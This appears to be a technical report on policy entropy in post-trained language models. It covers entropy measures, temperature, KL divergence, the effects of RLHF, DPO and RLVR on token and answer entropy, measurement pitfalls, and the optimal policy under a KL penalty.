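# Policy Entropy and the Safety of Post-Trained Language Models

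## Language models as policies, and what entropy measures

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the things it could say or do next. It is high when many continuations are about equally likely, and zero when only one is possible. The training that makes models helpful, safe or good at reasoning usually lowers it. Alignment researchers debated this narrowing in 2022 under the name "mode collapse". Whether the drop matters for safety is an open question. Some researchers link it to overconfidence and reduced exploration. Others think it only means the model has learned what to do, or doubt that entropy is the right quantity to monitor.

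### From text to policy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

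In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on the state of the world. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At the start of training, the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Later, its policy might be to turn the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise.

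For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually treats the whole answer as one action, because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. For an agent that uses tools, an action may also be a web search or a command to a computer. In all these cases, the model assigns probabilities to possible actions given a context, so we can measure how spread out those probabilities are.

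### Shannon entropy

The standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is the average of $-\ln p_i$, which is large for an unlikely outcome and zero for a certain one, so it can be read as average surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero only when one outcome has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

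Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms of the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum for four options, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is about 3.6 before training and 1.2 after.

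Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the model puts 0.97 on A, the entropy is 0.17 nats even when the correct answer is B.

For longer texts, researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average over the model's own outputs. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write the average as

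$$H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $H_t$ the entropy at position $t$. "Policy entropy" without further comment means this average. (Entropy over distinct answers is another quantity, and can behave differently.)

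Policy entropy is typically small. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model, on mathematics problems, its policy entropy started at about 0.25. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93 and 7 per cent has the same entropy, so the model was already, on average, fairly sure of its next token. Most of this entropy disappeared in the first 50 training steps, and the entropy then settled near zero. A rapid fall like this is called entropy collapse.

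### Sampling temperature

Anyone who runs a model can change its entropy without training it. The sampling program divides every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the distribution unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches one. The model's weights, and therefore the logits it computes for a given text, don't change. In the example, halving the temperature is equivalent to squaring the four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

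| Policy | Temperature | A, B, C, D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.08 |
| Broad | 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Broad | 2 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Narrow | 2 | 0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that raising the temperature at the time of use cannot fully repair a narrow policy. A temperature of 2 brings back much of the entropy but gives B, C and D equal probability. The broad policy ranked B above C and C above D, and no temperature can recover that ranking because the narrow policy's logits no longer contain it. Lambert warns that very high temperatures can also produce too many malformed answers, while very low ones can make all the samples alike.

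"Temperature" also has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), as in much of the older literature, it is the weight on an entropy bonus in the training objective. This weight acts during training and does change the model.

### Comparing two policies: KL divergence

Entropy describes one policy. To say how far training has moved a policy from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

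$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i} .$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In the example, it is 0.77 nats from the narrow policy to the broad one and 1.50 nats from the broad to the narrow. Nearly every draw from the narrow policy is an A, whose probability training had raised by a factor of 2.4. Most draws from the broad policy are B, C or D, whose probabilities training had reduced to nearly zero, and each of those adds a large term. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), a paper on automated theorem proving, has a similar pair of distributions, with divergences of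 1.48 in one direction and 0.58 in the other.

Entropy can stay the same even when the divergence is large. Reversing the broad policy, so that A has 0.1 and D has 0.4, leaves the entropy at 1.28 nats, although D is now the most likely answer and the divergence from the original is 0.46. A policy can also stay close to its reference and still lose diversity in specific regions, as Taricco points out.

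In post-training, the second distribution is normally that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers subtract a KL penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, from the reward. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference.

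### How post-training works

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more questions about capitals. Post-training is all the training that follows, and four post-training methods recur in the debate about entropy.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good example answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The loss is the one from pretraining, $-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the example answer. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer rather than to predict what users will ask.

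RLHF starts from comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that fits those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$; a lead of one point then means a preference 73 per cent of the time. The language model next writes answers of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize the expected score minus the KL penalty:

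$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without having the model write new answers. It works directly on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with the loss

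$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, compares with the rejected answer's, and it falls as this gap widens in favor of the chosen answer. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the rejected one more, and that the freed probability may go to outputs that are not in the training data.

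Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check instead of human judgments of quality. If the problem asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the check may be a set of tests. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty in this stage so that the policy can move further from its starting point.

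Developers apply these methods in sequence. The research institute Ai2, which published its training process for Tülu 3, trained the model on about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then used RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The entropy of a finished assistant therefore depends on several stages, and measuring that assistant alone cannot show which of them lowered it.

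### Rare behaviour and repeated samples

Because a policy is random, a single answer reveals little about what the model might do. Suppose that one sampled response to a prompt shows some behaviour with probability $p$, which this report calls the elicitation probability. The chance that a response does not show it is $1-p$. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of $n$ responses shows it is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

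$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

In the multiple-choice example, answer D has a probability of 0.1 under the broad policy, so ten samples include it at least once about 65 per cent of the time. Under the narrow policy, its probability is 0.01 and ten samples include it about 10 per cent of the time. A much rarer behaviour, with $p$ = 0.0001, has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of a hundred samples, but it is almost certain to occur at least once in a million responses in ordinary use.

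### The proposed links to safety

One proposed link between policy entropy and safety is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a policy puts 97 per cent probability on answers that are right only 70 per cent of the time, anyone who relies on those probabilities will trust the model too much. A related concern is honest hedging, or whether a model whose policy has narrowed still tells the user in words when it is unsure.

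Entropy also affects exploration, which matters most for agents. A model can learn only from the rewards of actions it tries, and a narrow policy tries few. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. Entropy matters for detection by the people who test models, because narrowing changes how often a harmful behaviour appears in a given number of samples. Some researchers propose tracking entropy itself as a warning sign of errors or of training gone wrong.

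Two other views compete with these. The first is that low entropy is desirable, since a reliable assistant should give the right answer every time. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as policy entropy falls in RLVR experiments, and Taricco, who takes entropy collapse seriously, also considers some of the reduction desirable when a model is learning to avoid wrong answers. The second view is that entropy is the wrong measure. Low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable under its own distribution, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* stresses that this does not make them right. High entropy may be just as uninformative, because a model can split its probability between two phrasings of the same sentence while putting nearly all of it on one meaning.

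## Entropy of tokens, answers and meanings

A model's wording and its answers can vary independently. This matters for safety because users often care which answer they get but rarely how it is phrased. Researchers therefore measure the entropy of tokens, answers and meanings separately, and training can raise one while lowering another.

### From tokens to answers

Token entropy, $H_t$, is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ of a response. It is a property of the position, not of the token that appears there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that the same token can have different entropies at two positions because the alternatives differ.

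Whole-response entropy treats each complete response $y$ as one outcome:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list all possible responses. But a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so whole-response entropy equals the expected total of the token entropies along a sampled response:

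$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right].$$

Policy entropy is this total divided by the response's length in tokens. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.25 nats per token has a total of about 250 nats.

To get answer entropy, researchers put all responses that give the same answer into one group $c$, add up their probabilities, and take the entropy over the groups:

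$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad H(C \mid x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x).$$

An exact identity connects it to whole-response entropy:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(Y \mid C, x).$$

The last term is the entropy that remains in the wording and reasoning once we know the answer. Training can change either term on the right without changing the other.

Suppose two models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in four tokens, counting the full stop. One, the wording model, writes "It is Canberra." or "That is Canberra." with equal probability. The other, the answer model, writes "It is Canberra." or "It is Sydney." with equal probability. Both models' outputs have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, because one token has two equally likely values and the other three are always the same.

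| Model | Average token entropy | Whole-response entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording model | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Answer model | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Policy entropy does not show that the answer model names the wrong city half the time. If the wording model were also equally likely to use a full stop or an exclamation mark, its token entropy would double to 0.35 and its answer entropy would still be zero. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) attributes the problem to the averaging, which counts every position equally, however little it matters to the answer.

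### Grouping responses by meaning

For a mathematics problem, a program can extract the final answers and compare them. Comparing free-text responses requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a common test, in which a small classifier estimates the probability that the first response entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The classifier also estimates the probability that the second entails the first, and the two responses share a group only if both probabilities exceed 0.5.

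This two-way test may separate two responses that give the same answer. For example, "Canberra, an inland city" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" doesn't entail "Canberra, an inland city". In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), versions of the test agreed with human judgements on roughly 80 to 89 per cent of pairs. Some measured answer entropy therefore comes from grouping errors.

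The next step is to estimate the probability of each group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which originally defined this "semantic entropy", adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled responses in each group, then averages $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the groups. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that this average gives every group the same weight, which is right only if the sampler drew the groups in proportion to their probabilities. If two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33 nats, while equal weighting gives 1.20. A simpler method is to estimate the probability of group $c$ as $n_c/N$, where $n_c$ is the number of the $N$ responses that fall into it. Counting avoids the weighting error and requires no access to the model's probabilities.

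### What reasoning training does at each level

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy and answer entropy before and after RLVR. They compared five RLVR models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. Each model wrote 32 responses to every question in five sets of mathematics problems. They averaged token entropy within each response and then across responses. They calculated answer entropy from how often each final answer occurred, treating all unfinished responses as one answer.

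| Starting model → RLVR model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
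| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every model on every problem set. Token entropy fell for three models and rose for ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the answer entropy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 2.37 nats (equivalent to about 11 equally likely answers) to 1.12 nats (about three) after RLVR, although its token entropy rose from 0.17 to 0.26. Of the two 7B models, Skywork-OR1 unexpectedly has the lower token entropy but the higher answer entropy.

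Multiplying average token entropy by mean length gives a rough estimate of whole-response entropy. For ProRL-1.5B, it falls from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats because the responses became shorter. For DAPO-32B, it rises from about 260 to 1,450 nats. Answer entropy accounts for less than two nats of each total. Nearly all of a reasoning model's entropy comes from variation in how it reaches an answer, so its token entropy is a poor measure of how many different answers it gives.

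These comparisons have some weaknesses. The three DeepSeek models had already learned from the responses of a stronger reasoning model, so only Qwen2.5-32B is a base model. Response length may also affect the answer entropies. DeepSeek-1.5B's responses averaged over 16,000 tokens on AIME 2024, with a limit of 32,768, and some probably ended unfinished. Training that shortens responses lets more of them finish, which alone can change the spread of answers. ProRL's rise in token entropy may be due to the steps its developers took to prevent entropy collapse.

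Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found the same fall in answer entropy with two small base models and 256 responses per question. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right, where RLVR often made the model more consistent in its wrong answers. Preference training can also reduce token entropy, which DPO cut by 34 per cent in *The Alignment Tax* (2026).

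The "leash" in Wu and colleagues' title refers to a drawback of this concentration. They counted the questions that each model solved at least once in many attempts, up to 8,192 on mathematics. Across mathematics and other tasks, an earlier version of ProRL-1.5B and its starting model had 2,400 solved questions in common. ProRL alone solved another 36, and the starting model alone solved another 163. In a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent of the questions at the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40 per cent and ProRL only 30. A model that appears to have lost a solution may still produce it with very low probability, since 8,192 failures show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.04 per cent. With so many attempts, a checker that looks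 only at final answers will also accept some lucky guesses.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that such losses belong to an early stage of training. The expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability, so RLVR at first reinforces tokens the model already produces often. Once those tokens are close to certain, rarer and better ones can gain probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms and tracked its entropy on test problems. Entropy collapsed under GRPO, but fell and then rose under the other three. It ended well above the base model's under one of these, GRPO-N, which learns only from worse-than-average responses.

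Models trained with the four algorithms all scored between 9.2 and 10.2 per cent on AIME 2025 with a single attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, the GRPO-N model solved 66.7 per cent of the problems and the GRPO model 46.7 per cent, a gap of six problems out of thirty. Yao and colleagues found that models with about the same single-attempt accuracy can have very different entropies, and that entropy can reverse direction during training. They tracked only one kind of entropy, so their results can't show whether the entropies of tokens, answers and meanings change together.

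### A minority of tokens carries most of the choices

Entropy also varies widely between positions, which an average doesn't show. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve competition problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. It was below 0.01 nats at about half of them and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth. The low-entropy half therefore adds at most 0.005 nats to the average, while the top fifth adds at least 0.13.

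Token entropy is lowest where the model finishes a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. It is highest at words such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait", which affect the direction of the reasoning that follows. Wang and colleagues call these "forking tokens". To test their influence, they set one sampling temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked far better than raising it elsewhere, where higher temperatures could produce nonsense.

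They then ran RLVR using updates from only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was higher than with training on all tokens, by 4.1 percentage points for a 32B model, 3.0 for a 14B model and 0.5 for an 8B model. Training the 8B model on the other 80 per cent gave much worse results. The forks also stayed largely in the same places after RLVR, with the trained 14B model and its base model sharing about 87 per cent of their high-entropy positions.

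So two models with the same policy entropy may have it at different tokens. A small fall in entropy at the forks could matter more than a larger fall spread over spelling and grammar. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), from the reasoning-model developer Skywork AI, recommends choosing between versions of a model by their entropy at the tokens where reasoning begins. However, high entropy at "thus" or "since" doesn't prove that the branches lead to different answers. Some forks are choices between synonyms, and the only way to identify them is to compare the completed responses.

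### Entropy depends on the role and on who wrote the text

A language model produces a next-token distribution at every position in a text, no matter who wrote it. Researchers can therefore measure a chat model's entropy on a user's message or a web page as well as on its own responses. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did this and found that the low entropy of post-trained models appears mainly in the assistant's turns and on the model's own text.

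In the first experiment, five chat models talked to a small model that played the user. All five had lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. These comparisons change the role, the author and the kind of text at once, so the next experiment separated these factors. Llama processed responses that it and four other models had written to the same 20 questions, presented as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own responses in every format, and the assistant format lowered it further.

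To check whether Llama's writing was simply easy to predict, the researchers tested every pairing of the five models. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. This difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion, so authorship alone can't explain the much larger gap between chat responses and web text.

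OLMo-3 32B has a released version from each stage of training. The base model did not have lower entropy on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning it did, but only in the assistant format. After DPO it did in all three formats, and RLVR widened the difference. Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and processed the text as the default assistant, and higher when it was instructed to play another character for one or both.

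Part of the explanation lies in the surprise, $-\ln p$, of the preceding token. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended tokens with different surprise $S$ to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy $H$ changed at the next position. The results roughly fit

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + b .$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text, so a surprising token was followed by higher entropy in all three settings. The constant $b$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its output entropy rose. Shifting them along the pattern for entropy had almost no effect.

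Chat models also settle on a subject early. Given eight open prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama's chat version chose the same topic far more often over 50 samples than its base version did. When researchers started the chat model's response to the food prompt with "Haggis is", its later entropy was higher than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect. When asked, the chat model could often report that someone else had written its opening, but it did so by a different mechanism that didn't use the internal signal for surprise.

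Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating many possible writers to acting as one of them. The entropy differences are consistent across five model families, but the claim that models recognize their own text goes further than this evidence. A model's own text is mostly unsurprising to it, and even a base model has lower entropy after unsurprising text, which makes the text it generates next less surprising too. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training may have amplified this loop. The models they tested were much less capable than the strongest models of 2026, their prompts were simple, and they didn't test agents, whose contexts mix their own text with documents and tool outputs.

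Even so, a single entropy value describes a model only in a certain role and on a certain kind of text. If half of an agent's log consists of its own words at 0.1 nats and half of retrieved documents at 1.7, the average is 0.9, which describes neither half. The results also affect safety tests that supply the start of the model's response, such as the first words of a harmful answer. Such an opening can raise the model's entropy above its level in normal use, and what the model does next may not show how it would behave without it.

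### Why measurements are hard to compare

Anyone reporting entropy has to choose which model scores the text. In *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.88 nats on most tokens of its own reasoning. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 1.37 on the same tokens. The two models largely agreed on which positions were uncertain, so the ranking of positions carries over better than the level. (Comparing a model's entropy on its own text with its surprise on human text tests yet another property, entropy calibration.)

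Temperature affects measured entropy in two ways. It changes each distribution directly if the researcher applies it before computing the entropy, and it changes which text the model continues from. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled long continuations from a base model at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed about level. At lower temperatures it declined along the text as unsurprising tokens accumulated, and at a high temperature it rose. A measurement over 300 tokens can therefore differ from one over 3,000 even if nothing else changes. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Wu and colleagues used 0.6 and had the sampler discard the least likely tokens, so the two groups' absolute entropy values aren't directly comparable.

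The order of averaging also matters. If one response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 0.1, the mean of the two response averages is 0.30, while the mean over all 1,000 tokens is 0.14.

The choice of questions can affect entropy more than any of this, particularly answer entropy. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-1.5B had an answer entropy of 0.46 nats on MATH500 and 2.15 on the harder AIME 2024. Its token entropy was nearly the same on both, at 0.42 and 0.45.

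Answer entropy also depends on the number of samples. With $k$ samples it can't exceed $\ln k$, which is 2.3 nats for 10 samples and 5.5 for 256, and small samples miss rare answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* divides by $\ln k$ so that results always lie between 0 and 1, but the normalized values still depend on $k$. A model that splits evenly between two answers scores about 0.30 with 10 samples and 0.13 with 256, so comparisons are safer when $k$ is the same throughout.

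### Measuring a model from outside

Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute all of these quantities. If a model is available only through a provider's interface, what outsiders can compute depends on what the interface returns. If it returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, they can still bound the token entropy. Suppose the listed tokens cover 99 per cent of the probability and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The missing 1 per cent adds about 0.05 nats if it all belongs to one token and about 0.16 nats if it is spread evenly over the rest. The gap between these bounds is large for a policy whose average entropy may be only 0.25 nats.

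If the interface returns only text, token entropy mostly can't be measured. An outsider can estimate it for the first token by sending the same prompt many times, but later positions require many samples from each exact context. Answer entropy can still be measured, because it requires only repeated responses and a way to group them. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods work on closed models but need several runs per question and a separate entailment model. The result depends on the whole service, including any hidden instructions and sampling settings, so a change in answer entropy between two dates doesn't prove that the provider has retrained the model.

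## What the training objective asks the model to become

Training usually stops before the model reaches the optimum, the best policy the objective allows, but the optimum still helps identify the cause of a collapse. If the optimum has low entropy, longer training and better algorithms will bring the model closer to collapse, and only a different objective can prevent it. If the optimum has high entropy, a collapse must come from the training process.

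### Reward alone

Without a KL penalty, the objective for a given prompt is the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$. This is a weighted average, so no policy can do better than one that always gives the response with the highest reward. If a single response has the highest reward, the best policy has zero entropy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this "distribution collapse".

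Several responses often tie for the highest reward, as normally happens in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always repeats one correct response then scores exactly as well as one that gives every correct response the model can produce.

A model can collapse even when many different outputs would earn the same reward. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, describes a model trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many texts get the full reward, and repeating "Paris" doesn't increase it, but the model ended up with very low entropy, repeating the word as often as it could.

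### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two terms in the brackets combine into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}} .$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution $\pi^*$:

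$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

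The penalty itself has two parts:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

A KL penalty includes an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$, but it also favours responses that are likely under the reference model. This second term keeps the text fluent.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, A, B and C. A and B are right and earn a reward of 1, and C is wrong and earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for a right answer is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the factor for C is 1. After rescaling, A has probability 0.625, B has 0.375 and C has about 0.00001. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66 nats. The table also shows what happens if B earns 0.9 instead of 1.

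| Policy | A, B, C if B earns 1 | Entropy (nats) | A, B, C if B earns 0.9 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.625, 0.375, 0.00 | 0.66 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

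If A and B have the same reward, the entropy stops falling once C is gone, however small $\beta$ becomes. The entropy can even end up higher than the reference model's. For example, if the reference model assigns probability 0.8 to one wrong answer and 0.1 to each of two right ones, its entropy is 0.64 nats. At small $\beta$, the optimal policy splits its probability evenly between the two right answers, which raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small enough $\beta$ removes all variety.

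### Small reward gaps and old habits

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, built their analysis on the ratio between two responses' probabilities in the optimum. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

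If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ makes the higher-reward response about 1.1 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it makes that response $e^{100}$ times as likely, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

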